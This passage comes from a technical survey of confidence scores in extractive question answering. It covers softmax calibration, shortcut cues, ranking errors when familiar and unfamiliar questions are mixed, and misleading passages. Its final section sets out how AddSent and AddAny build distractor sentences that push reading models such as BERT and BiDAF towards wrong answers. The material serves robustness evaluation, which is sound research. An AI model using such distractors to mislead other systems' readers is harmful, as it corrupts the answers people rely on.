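Each tenfold increase in the number of rivals requires a lead 2.3 logits larger to keep the same probability. The effect is stronger when a system multiplies start and end probabilities. With a lead of 6 logits for both the start and the end, the product is 0.64 with 100 rivals and 0.08 with 1,000.

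*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this result. If all logits lie within a range of width $\delta$, the probability of any one of $n$ items is at most $e^{\delta}/n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The paper applies the result to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer such as BERT weighs other tokens when it processes each token, and which also uses softmax. In its experiments, a small model trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 put nearly all its attention on the right item. On larger sets the attention spread out, even though the values came from the same range.

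How much the formula matters for real passages is an empirical question. Most tokens in a passage are poor candidates with logits so low that they barely affect the score. The score depends more on the number of plausible candidates, such as the dates when the question asks for a date. A larger number of plausible candidates also makes a mistake more likely, so a lower score may be appropriate for a longer passage. Ranking errors arise when the number of plausible candidates and the chance of error do not change together. A wrong answer from a short passage can then score above a correct answer from a long one.

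Kamath and colleagues provide indirect evidence that passage length matters. They trained a calibrator, a second small model, to predict whether the reader's answer was correct from the top five softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Without the passage length, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length therefore contains information about correctness that the probabilities lack. But typical lengths differ between datasets, so the calibrator may partly have used length to recognise the dataset.

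Repeated mentions of the right answer also split the probability. Suppose the answer appears twice and the model scores both mentions equally, far above everything else. Each mention gets a start probability of 0.5 and an end probability of 0.5, so each span gets 0.25. The other half of the probability goes to pairs that start at one mention and end at the other. With $k$ equal mentions, each span gets only $1/k^2$. Even though both mentions give the same answer, the MaxProb of 0.25 is lower than that of a wrong answer that appears once and gets 0.40.

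*Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (Cheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to combine mentions by scoring an answer string as the sum of the probabilities of all spans with those words. This helps, but in the example it recovers only 0.50, because the mismatched pairs still hold some of the probability. Some mentions may also be irrelevant. In one of the paper's TriviaQA examples, "Joan Rivers" occurs three times in the document, but only two of the occurrences support the answer.

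### What training guarantees, and for which data

Neither property of softmax prevents MaxProb from being a good confidence score. A model could in principle learn to produce logits whose softmax equals the true probability of each candidate, and log loss rewards exactly that. Let $x$ be a question with its passage, $p(x)$ its probability in the training distribution, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that an annotator marks span $y$ as the answer. If the model gives the span a probability of $q(y \mid x)$, its expected loss is

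$$L = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x) .$$

We can split this into a part that the model cannot change and a part that it can:

$$L = \sum_x p(x)\left[-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) + \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] .$$

The first sum in the brackets does not contain $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every span. The loss is therefore lowest when $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ for every $x$ that occurs in training. At this minimum, MaxProb is the probability that an annotator would mark the model's answer. With one reference answer per question, this is the true chance of a match, so ranking by MaxProb is the best possible.

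The argument fails under distribution shift because the bracket is weighted by $p(x)$. If an input never occurs in the training distribution, $p(x)$ is zero, so the model's output for that input doesn't affect the expected loss. The argument also fails if $p(y \mid x)$ changes. If the new annotators mark "Santa Clara" where the old ones marked "Santa Clara, California", a model that has learned the old habits perfectly will assign the wrong probabilities.

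The proof also assumes that the model can match $p(y \mid x)$ for every input, which no real network does. Even the SQuAD test questions are new to the model, so the score is useful on them only because the model generalises. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that no simple, smooth adjustment of the model's outputs would reduce its loss much, and proves that such a model is close to calibrated.

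If a model choosing between two candidates per question gives its top answer 0.90 but is right only 70% of the time, its average loss is $-0.7\ln 0.9 - 0.3\ln 0.1$, or 0.76. Replacing 0.90 with 0.70 would reduce the loss to 0.61. A well-trained model should have no such easy improvements left. Błasiok and colleagues consider this plausible for deep networks but do not prove that training achieves it. The guarantee applies only to averages over the training distribution, so it implies weak calibration there but does not establish that the scores rank answers correctly on other distributions.

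The BERT reader that Kamath and colleagues trained on SQuAD fits this account. It looked underconfident on SQuAD because each test question has several reference answers and each training question has only one. When they kept only one reference answer per test question, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but remained overconfident on the other datasets.

### Cues that work in training and mislead later

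The proof allows a model to do anything on unfamiliar inputs, but in practice models keep using the cues that predicted the answer in training. One such cue is word overlap, since the answer tends to be in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

Suppose each training question has two plausible spans, and the one in the sentence that best matches the question is correct 88% of the time. If the model has no other cue, it minimizes its loss by giving that span a probability of 0.88, which corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2 logits, over the other span. In a new domain, the span in the best-matching sentence might be correct only 40% of the time. The same model would still produce a MaxProb of 0.88, so it would be badly overconfident there despite being perfectly calibrated in training.

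Chen and Durrett give an example from AddSent. The question is when Super Bowl 50 took place, and the passage gives the date as February 7, 2016. An added sentence mentions a "Champ Bowl" and the date August 18, 1991, and a standard BERT reader picks that date. If the wrong date's logit is 2 above the true date's and all other spans are negligible, the wrong date gets a probability of 0.88 and the true date gets 0.12. MaxProb would also be 0.88 if the true date led by 2 logits, because it depends on the size of the lead and not on which span is ahead. It therefore drops only when the misleading cue and the genuine evidence are about equally strong, reaching 0.50 at a tie. A correct answer to another question with a lead of only 1 logit would get 0.73 and rank below this wrong answer.

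There is good experimental evidence that reading models learn such cues. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built harder and easier versions of examples from SQuAD. In the harder version, the model had to recognise a paraphrase. For instance, one passage contained two dates, so to answer "When did Luther graduate?" the model had to connect graduating with receiving a master's degree. The easier version left out the sentence with the other date, so the word "when" was enough to find the answer. BiDAF, a reading model that predates BERT, scored an F1 of 69% on the harder questions when trained only on harder examples, but 55% when 90% of its training examples were easy. BERT showed the same trend.

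Lai and colleagues also found that the cue was easier to learn. BERT took 250 steps to reach an F1 of 90% on the easy training questions and 350 steps on the hard ones. To reach 91%, it needed 96 units of its last hidden layer for the easy questions and 384 for the hard ones. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show that relying on cues also keeps confidence high.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They tested the reader from DrQA, an early system for answering questions from Wikipedia, on SQuAD. They left the passage intact and repeatedly deleted the word in each question that mattered least to the model's confidence, as long as the model kept exactly the same answer span.

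The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. With every word except "did" deleted, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across the validation set, the shortened questions averaged 2.27 words, and confidence fell only slightly. On 200 of the questions, people had an F1 of 80.6 with the full wording and 31.7 with the shortened wording.

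In another example, the passage says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. When "Broncos", the first word removed, was taken out, the question no longer specified a team, yet the model's start probability rose from 0.90 to 0.92 and its end probability slipped from 0.89 to 0.88. Both were still near 0.9 when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?", and they dropped to 0.40 and 0.50 only when "Where" was removed. The model's confidence seems to have come mostly from finding a place near a mention of practising.

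The experiment is limited evidence about ranking. Feng and colleagues searched for deletions that would leave the answer unchanged, so the shortened questions are a worst case, not a sample of what users type. The answers in these examples were also correct, so the high scores did not rank wrong answers above right ones. The deletions do show that the score can be almost independent of words that determine the correct answer. If a new passage contained a different place near a mention of practising, the model could still give that place a high score.

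Feng and colleagues got similar results with versions of the model saved after every round of training, so excessive training alone does not explain the results. Further training helped when it taught the model to spread its probabilities evenly on the shortened questions while still answering the full ones. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the average length of a shortened question rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened questions instead brought no improvement.

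*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), a study of three kinds of question-answering model, connects these cues to distractors. An added sentence was more likely to mislead the reading model if it contained all the question words the model had relied on for the original passage. Wald, Feder and Greenfeld proved in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses cues whose meaning varies across several domains must be miscalibrated in at least one of those domains.

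### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks can become more confident as an input moves further from the training data. The units in these networks pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

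Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. From some point on, $\alpha x$ stays in one region, where the difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $r$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_r(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_r)\cdot x + (a_k - a_r) .$$

The vectors $v$ and constants $a$ are specific to that region. If no two classes have the same $v$, the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit for almost every $x$, and MaxProb approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only slows this. The result also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues show that in radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to the training examples, the predicted class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

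The theorem applies only if inputs can grow without limit and the network is linear within each region. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It fits text even less well, because a passage is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and tokens cannot be scaled up. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, so the number of possible inputs is finite and the logit gap has a maximum. Veličković and colleagues prove that with a finite vocabulary, a transformer's attention logits stay within fixed limits however long the text is.

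Transformers are not linear within regions either. Attention multiplies functions of the input together, and layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size. BERT applies layer normalisation just before computing the start and end scores, which limits the length of the vectors $T_i$ and therefore the size of the logits $S \cdot T_i$. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in idealised, infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers, a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data.

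A bounded logit gap can still be large. If one candidate's logit is 10 higher than each of 300 others, MaxProb is 0.99. In small experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, the outputs of networks with layer normalisation levelled off outside the training range, while the outputs of ordinary networks kept growing. If a QA model's logits levelled off with one span far ahead, the score would stop rising but remain high. So Hein's theorem proves that high confidence far from the data is unavoidable in some networks, but it does not explain the high scores of transformers reading text.

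Learned features are a more likely cause. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) examined why image classifiers are sometimes confident about unfamiliar pictures. They found that logits growing far from the training data contributed less than feature overlap, where the network's last layer represented some unfamiliar pictures much like training pictures. In question answering, the equivalent would be a distractor that produces the same internal features as a real answer. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the results on cues support it, but the measurements of overlap come from images.

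### Why a lower score on unfamiliar data is not enough

Pearce and colleagues also present the strongest evidence in favour of softmax confidence. When they used it to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the datasets and the network. Methods designed for this task typically raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

One explanation for lower softmax scores on unfamiliar images is that networks learn to detect the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image often lacks these features, so it produces a shorter vector in the last layer, which has the same effect on softmax as a higher temperature. It may also contain the features in unusual combinations, which changes the vector's direction. In a BERT reader, layer normalisation keeps the length of the vectors roughly constant, so a lower score would have to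 come mainly from their direction.

Kamath and colleagues found that MaxProb was generally lower on the unfamiliar datasets than on SQuAD. When a classifier trained on digits is given pictures of clothing, every prediction is wrong, so any drop in confidence helps identify errors. But a reading model gets many unfamiliar questions right, so the size of the drop matters.

When MaxProb was about 0.6, Kamath and colleagues' model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. Suppose a system has 100 SQuAD answers with a score of 0.6 and 100 answers on the other datasets with a score of 0.7, and that 55% of the second group are right. If the system can show only 100 answers and picks those with the highest scores, it will show the second group and get 55 right instead of about 80.

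To rank the two groups correctly, MaxProb has to fall with accuracy, so that a higher score means a better chance of being right whichever group the answer comes from. In this example, the unfamiliar answers would have to score below 0.6. Too large a fall also causes errors. If every unfamiliar answer scored below 0.1, a threshold would reject the many correct ones before the least reliable SQuAD answers. If all the questions come from the new domain, a fall that leaves the order of the answers unchanged does not harm the ranking.

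## Ranking errors when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed

A deployed question-answering system usually receives some questions that resemble its training data and some that don't, and it applies one threshold to all of them. Its confidence score therefore has to rank answers across the two groups as well as within each. A score that ranks answers perfectly within each group can still rank them poorly when the groups are combined.

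### Two perfect rankings that combine badly

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from domain A, 80 of them correctly, and 100 from domain B, 40 of them correctly. Within each domain, every correct answer scores above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1 in both. But B's wrong answers all score above A's correct ones. Ranked by score, the combined list starts with B's 40 correct answers, followed by B's 60 wrong ones, A's 80 correct ones and A's 20 wrong ones.

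The 120 correct and 80 wrong answers form 9,600 pairs.

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| B | B | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| B | A | 800 | 800 |
| A | B | 4,800 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 4,800/9,600, or 0.50, no better than chance. Every misranked pair combines a correct answer from A with a wrong answer from B, so none appears in a test on A or B alone. If 80% of the displayed answers must be correct, a single threshold lets the system show only 50 of the 200 answers, made up of B's correct answers and ten of its wrong ones. With a separate threshold for each domain, it could show all 120 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, for 75% coverage.

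Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \sum_h P(g \mid \text{correct})\, P(h \mid \text{wrong})\, \text{AUROC}_{gh}$$

$\text{AUROC}_{gh}$ is the chance that a correct answer from domain $g$ outscores a wrong one from domain $h$. In the example, pairs with a correct answer from A and a wrong one from B have weight $80/120 \times 60/80 = 1/2$.

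Kallus and Zhou, who studied scores that rank people, trained a model on a dataset of criminal defendants to predict who would not reoffend. AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But when they compared defendants across groups, Black defendants who did not reoffend scored higher than white defendants who reoffended in only 60% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend scored higher than Black defendants who reoffended in 81%. The scores were well calibrated in both groups, so a low cross-group figure does not prove that a better ranking exists. It can also arise because the outcome is more common in one group.

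The harm depends on which domain has the higher scores. If all of A's answers outscored all of B's, only the 800 pairs with a correct answer from B and a wrong one from A would be misordered, and AUROC would be 0.92. Overconfidence on unfamiliar questions does more harm because it ranks answers from the domain with more errors higher.

The number of domains also affects the pooled AUROC. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one within each domain, but ranks answers from different domains by domain alone. If $K$ domains are equally common and half the answers in each are correct, the pooled AUROC is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2K}$, which is 0.75 for two domains and 0.55 for ten.

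Pooling can also make a score appear to rank answers better than it does within each domain. Suppose every answer in A gets 0.8 and every answer in B gets 0.4. AUROC is 0.50 in each domain because all the scores are tied, but the pooled AUROC is 0.71. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a six-item example in which AUC is 0.89 overall but only 0.50 in one of the two clusters.

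Real data show the same effect. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares pairs of correct and incorrect attempts by language models. For one certainty score, AUROC was 0.58 when both attempts were at the same question and 0.80 when they were at different questions. AUROC over all pairs was also 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) avoids this by averaging the AUROC of each part of its benchmark. That average suits a system with a separate threshold for each dataset, but with a single threshold, how answers from different domains rank against each other also matters. The score that gives A 0.8 and B 0.4 would let the system show all of A's answers at 80% accuracy, twice the coverage of the score that ranked answers perfectly within each domain. A test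 on mixed questions therefore needs both the pooled and the separate figures.

### A SQuAD reader on mixed questions

Kamath and colleagues introduced this kind of test to question answering. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on five mixtures, each with 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one other dataset, without labels identifying each question's source. Every question had an answer in its passage.

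They used only the HotpotQA questions that the dataset's creators had classified as hard. Kamath (2020) gives a practical reason in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiments. The reader's exact match was 60% on HotpotQA's full training set but 45% on its validation set, which contains only hard questions.

A perfect ranking reaches 80% accuracy at a coverage equal to the model's overall accuracy divided by 0.8. The model's exact-match score on each mixture therefore determines the highest possible coverage at 80% accuracy.

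| Dataset mixed with SQuAD | Exact match on that dataset | Exact match on the mixture | Best possible coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| HotpotQA | 44.9% | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Natural Questions | 42.8% | 61.9% | 77.3% |
| NewsQA | 40.5% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| SearchQA | 18.0% | 49.5% | 61.8% |

A perfect ranking would reach an average coverage of 74.9%, compared with 48.2% for MaxProb. The difference was larger at 90% accuracy, where coverage was 66.6% for a perfect ranking and 21.1% for MaxProb.

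MaxProb still ranked answers far better than chance. Its risk-coverage AUC was 20.5, compared with 9.6 for a perfect ranking and about 40 for a random one. This is about 0.36 on Cattelan and Silva's scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random.

Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions contributes to the gap between MaxProb's ranking and a perfect one because the same score corresponds to different accuracy in different datasets. Answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 were about 80% accurate on SQuAD but 45% accurate on the other datasets. A single threshold treats these answers alike, so it accepts too many answers to unfamiliar questions and too few to familiar ones.

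The effect is visible in the answers the system displayed at 80% accuracy. Kamath and colleagues report that 62% of these were to SQuAD questions, and 92% of those were right. The other 38% were to unfamiliar questions, and 58% of those were right. Combined with the coverage and the reader's overall accuracy, these figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate the withheld answers were.

| Answers | Approximate number out of 8,000 | Share correct |
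|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, shown | 2,380 | 92% |
| SQuAD, withheld | 1,620 | 64% |
| Other dataset, shown | 1,480 | 58% |
| Other dataset, withheld | 2,520 | 28% |

The calculation is approximate because it combines averages over the five mixtures. It suggests that the withheld SQuAD answers were right more often than the unfamiliar answers the system gave. If the system had given 100 typical withheld SQuAD answers in place of 100 typical unfamiliar ones, coverage would have stayed the same and about six more of the answers given would have been right. The same calculation for the 90% target gives a smaller difference, 74% against 71%.

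These group averages probably understate how much a better ranking could gain. The best answers to swap are those near the threshold, where a withheld SQuAD answer is more likely to be right than the average withheld SQuAD answer, and a shown unfamiliar answer is less likely to be right than the average shown one. Among answers scored 0.6, SQuAD answers were right more often than unfamiliar ones by 35 percentage points.

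Every wrong answer the system showed scored at least as high as every correct answer it withheld. With about 800 such wrong answers and 1,740 such correct ones, there were about 1.4 million misordered pairs.

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs misordered across the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Other dataset | 51% | 47% |
| Other dataset | Other dataset | 25% | 31% |
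| SQuAD | SQuAD | 16% | 13% |
| Other dataset | SQuAD | 8% | 9% |

In nearly half the misordered pairs, a correct SQuAD answer was ranked below a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question. But this is the most common kind of pair, so its share of the errors is no larger than expected. Pairs within the unfamiliar dataset accounted for more of the errors than expected. Mixing is therefore only part of the problem, because MaxProb also had trouble ranking the answers to unfamiliar questions against each other.

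### Why one domain at a time is easier

Kamath and colleagues varied the proportion of SQuAD questions in the test set from none to all. On mixtures, a trained calibrator had a clearly better risk-coverage AUC than MaxProb. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all came from another dataset, the two were almost equal.

Let $a_S(s)$ be the share of SQuAD answers with MaxProb $s$ that are correct, and let $a_U(s)$ be the same share for an unfamiliar dataset. Suppose both rise with $s$. Ordering answers by $s$ then also orders them by $a_S(s)$ if all the questions come from SQuAD, or by $a_U(s)$ if they all come from the unfamiliar dataset. Overconfidence doesn't harm the ranking in either case, because it changes the level of the curve but not the order of the answers along it.

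On a mixture, a SQuAD answer with score $s$ should rank above an unfamiliar one with score $s'$ whenever $a_S(s)$ is greater than $a_U(s')$, but MaxProb compares $s$ with $s'$. A calibrator that can partly distinguish the datasets, for example by passage length, can lower the scores of unfamiliar answers relative to SQuAD answers. This correction helps on a mixture but does little when every question comes from the same dataset.

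Varshney and colleagues found a similarly small difference when they tested a SQuAD-trained BERT reader on the same five datasets one at a time. The average risk-coverage AUC was 46.7 with MaxProb and 45.9 with a calibrator trained only on SQuAD. On SQuAD itself, the AUCs were 6.7 and 6.2.

MaxProb can match a calibrator and still rank unfamiliar answers poorly. Lower accuracy explains most, but probably not all, of the rise from 6.7 to 46.7. If Varshney and colleagues' reader was about as accurate as Kamath and colleagues' reader, a perfect ranking would average about 26 on the five datasets and a random one about 61. On the scale from 0 for perfect to 1 for random, MaxProb would then score about 0.59 on the unfamiliar datasets and 0.28 on SQuAD. The exact values are uncertain because this estimate combines two separately trained readers, but the difference is large.

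So $a_U(s)$ seems to rise less steeply than $a_S(s)$. On an unfamiliar dataset, answers with a higher MaxProb are still more likely to be right, but MaxProb separates right from wrong answers less sharply. Correcting the level of each domain's scores would fix the ranking between domains but would not improve this separation.

### Acceptable answers that count as wrong

Some apparent ranking errors may be marking errors, as the "Santa Clara" example showed. Kamath and colleagues checked for this by taking the 1,000 answers marked wrong that had the highest confidence scores from their calibrator and reading a random 100 of them.

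With TriviaQA as the unfamiliar dataset, 62% of these confident errors were valid alternative answers or spans slightly different from the reference, compared with 34% for HotpotQA. The high confidence was justified for these answers. The sample includes only the calibrator's most confident errors, so these percentages do not apply to all of MaxProb's errors.

Some of the opposite errors, correct answers with low confidence, also look less serious. In the TriviaQA sample, the passage gave too little evidence for 25% of these answers. Kamath describes a question about several dog breeds whose passage mentions only two of them. On HotpotQA, 65% of the low-confidence correct answers were the only plausible span in the passage. One question asked for a length and the passage contained just one, so the model could have found it without the reasoning the question was meant to require. Exact match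 counts these answers as correct, though a cautious system might reasonably withhold them.

Other cases were genuine failures to recognise a good answer. In 45% of the TriviaQA sample, the reader had to connect expressions that were far apart in the passage, such as "the tire company" and an earlier mention of Michelin. Another 16% contained wording that would be unusual in the training data, such as "said bye bye" for "banned".

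Strict marking could also distort the comparison between datasets. SQuAD's test questions have several reference answers, while many questions in the other datasets have only one, so a near miss is more likely to count as correct on SQuAD. But with a single reference answer per question, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD, as the previous section described, and still overconfident on the other datasets.

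This control shows that marking explains some but not all of the difference. If MaxProb is well calibrated on SQuAD, about 60% of the SQuAD answers with a score of 0.6 should be right. The gap to the other datasets at that score would then shrink from 35 percentage points to roughly 15.

The evidence that MaxProb means different things in different datasets is stronger than the evidence for an accuracy gap at the threshold, where the withheld SQuAD answers were 64% accurate and the unfamiliar answers shown were 58% accurate. If one in seven of the unfamiliar answers marked wrong was in fact acceptable, the two groups would be equally accurate, unless more lenient marking also raised the accuracy of the SQuAD answers.

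### Recognising unfamiliar questions is not enough

Kamath and colleagues tested a detector that withholds answers to unfamiliar questions, which could help if those answers score too high. It did worse than MaxProb on all their measures. Its risk-coverage AUC was 24.2, against 20.5 for MaxProb (lower is better), and it allowed less coverage at both 80% accuracy and 90% accuracy, where it covered 14.3% of questions against MaxProb's 21.1%.

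Even a detector that perfectly separated SQuAD questions from the others would not have been enough. If it always scored SQuAD questions higher and otherwise left the order to chance, the system would show every SQuAD answer, right or wrong, before any others.

Given the reader's accuracy on each dataset, this order would have an average risk-coverage AUC of about 25.5. Coverage at 80% accuracy would be about 51%, slightly higher than with MaxProb, but only because the reader's 81% accuracy on SQuAD is just above the target. At 90% accuracy, coverage would be almost zero, because a random selection of SQuAD answers is only 81% correct.

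A good ranking of mixed questions therefore needs both the domain, which helps to compare familiar answers with unfamiliar ones, and MaxProb, which helps to compare answers within a domain.

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are the reverse case. They closely resemble ordinary SQuAD questions, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag them, but a reader trained only on SQuAD 1.1 gets every one wrong because it always returns a span. MaxProb identified them poorly, as described earlier, and the calibrator did little better, raising exact match only from 53.1% to 54.0%.

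### Tests with other data and models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two mixtures, also with a SQuAD-trained BERT reader. They scored confidence by passing the logit sum through a small classifier. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 49.2% on SQuAD mixed with Natural Questions, close to Kamath and colleagues' average, but only 38.4% on SQuAD mixed with HotpotQA.

The AUROC values were 0.72 and 0.58. The paper describes AUROC as the area under a risk-coverage curve, which is a different measure, so the coverage figures are safer to rely on. The 11-point difference in coverage is more likely to arise because the score is less informative about questions that require combining several facts. Lower accuracy on HotpotQA probably does not explain it, since Kamath and colleagues' reader did slightly better on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions.

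These two studies and the one by Varshney and colleagues all used BERT readers trained on SQuAD. Their results agree but do not establish how large the problem is for stronger extractive models. A more accurate reader would make fewer errors on unfamiliar questions, which would narrow the difference between domains even if its confidence scores were no better.

Results from Si and colleagues suggest that the mismatch is not limited to models trained on SQuAD. Their reader was trained on Natural Questions, and even after temperature scaling, its calibration error was higher on the out-of-domain datasets, including SQuAD. The same score therefore probably still corresponded to different levels of accuracy on different datasets. They tested each dataset separately, so it is unknown how much mixing them would worsen the ranking.

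A newer study of a related task shows that confidence can also stop ranking predictions reliably within a single domain. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained BERT to mark the names of people, organisations and places in US company filings. Like an extractive question-answering model, it selects spans of text. Its confidence in each span was the average softmax probability of the words in it.

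| Test data | F1 | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 70.3% | 0.922 | 0.102 |
| Financial news | 38.3% | 0.633 | 0.071 |
| Tweets | 24.1% | 0.615 | 0.074 |

Zheng and colleagues liken the fall in AUROC to the failure that Kamath and colleagues found. However, Zheng and colleagues did not mix the domains, so differences in confidence levels between domains cannot have caused the fall. The scores became much worse at separating right from wrong spans within the news articles and within the tweets. Calibration error did not rise, so a developer who monitored only ECE would have missed the problem.

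The test sets had about 300 sentences each, and the training set had about 1,000, far fewer than SQuAD's 88,000 questions. The size of the drop may not carry over to question answering. But the drop does show that good ranking within a new domain is not guaranteed, and the account of the two rising curves depends on it.

Movahhedrad and colleagues provide evidence from a larger and more recent model, though not an extractive one. They reanalysed 11,019 answers from the 12-billion-parameter language model Stable LM 2 12B, covering conversational questions about passages, trivia, exam questions and school mathematics. Each answer had 35 uncertainty scores, and they compared every score with every other.

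On a held-out half of the answers, one score beat the other in all four tasks in 239 of the 595 comparisons. In 66 of these, the score that was better in every task was worse at ranking some mixture of the tasks. When Movahhedrad and colleagues adjusted each score to have a similar distribution in every task, without changing how it ranked answers within any task, all 66 reversals disappeared. The reversals were therefore caused by differences in scale between tasks, as in the example of domains A and B.

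Reversals of this kind do not always occur. Movahhedrad and colleagues also compared MaxProb with three other confidence scores for the image classifier ResNet-50, using photographs with four families of artificial corruption. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score was better for every family, and none of these 15 results reversed on held-out images under any mixture of the four families.

The language-model results also depended on how the researchers marked the answers. In the half of the data that was not held out, they had found 62 reversals between pairs of scores in which one score was better at every task. Only 13 of these recurred in the held-out answers under all three definitions of a correct answer. For the conversational questions, the main definition required the model's answer to match the reference character for character. This is stricter than SQuAD's exact match, which ignores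 capitals, punctuation and articles.

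## Ranking errors on adversarially modified passages

MaxProb ranks answers far better than chance on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. It does much worse on familiar SQuAD passages to which researchers have added one misleading sentence. In one test on these passages, a strong model's most confident answers were only slightly more accurate than its answers overall. In another, a weaker model's most confident answers were very inaccurate.

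### How the misleading sentences are made

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built AddSent to test whether reading models can tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a paragraph about Peyton Manning gives the answer, John Elway. After they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, an ensemble of BiDAF models changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

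AddSent produces such sentences in four steps:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest words in a space of word vectors, where words with similar uses lie close together. In the example, "Super Bowl XXXIII" becomes "Champ Bowl XXXIV" and 38 becomes 37.
2. The program looks up a fake answer of the same type as the real one in a fixed list of 26 types. For a person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean".
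3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the correct answer. The jersey number in the example probably comes from one of these corrections.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent runs the model on each and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If step 1 changes nothing, or step 4 leaves no sentences, the passage stays unchanged. AddOneSent picks one of the remaining sentences at random, so every model gets the same passages.

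AddAny does not need grammatical sentences. It starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{F1}] = \sum_a P(a)\,\text{F1}(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the model's probability for answer $a$. The search stops once the model's top answer has no words in common with the correct one. A variant called AddCommon uses only common words and leaves out the rest of the question's vocabulary.

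AddOneSent is the easiest of these to interpret as a test of confidence. The model has no influence on which sentence is added, so its accuracy at each confidence level is a fair estimate for passages of this kind.

AddSent favours sentences that produce wrong answers, which lowers accuracy. Its effect on the ranking is less obvious because it selects sentences without considering how confident those answers are. Suppose a passage has five candidate sentences, and the true answer wins with four of them while the fake answer wins narrowly with the fifth. AddOneSent records a correct answer four times out of five, while AddSent always records an error. That error has a low MaxProb because the fake answer won narrowly. Extra errors of this kind would make the ranking look better than it does on AddOneSent. AddSent can also choose different sentences for different models, so two models' confidence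 scores may come from different passages.

AddAny affects confidence more directly, because its search uses the same probabilities that determine MaxProb. The search lowers the expected F1 by taking probability away from the correct answer, but that probability does not have to go to a single wrong answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong answers share no words with it, the expected F1 is 0.3 whether one wrong answer gets the remaining 0.7 or two get 0.35 each. MaxProb is 0.7 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. AddAny therefore reliably causes errors, but the model is not necessarily confident in them.

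### Which questions they affect

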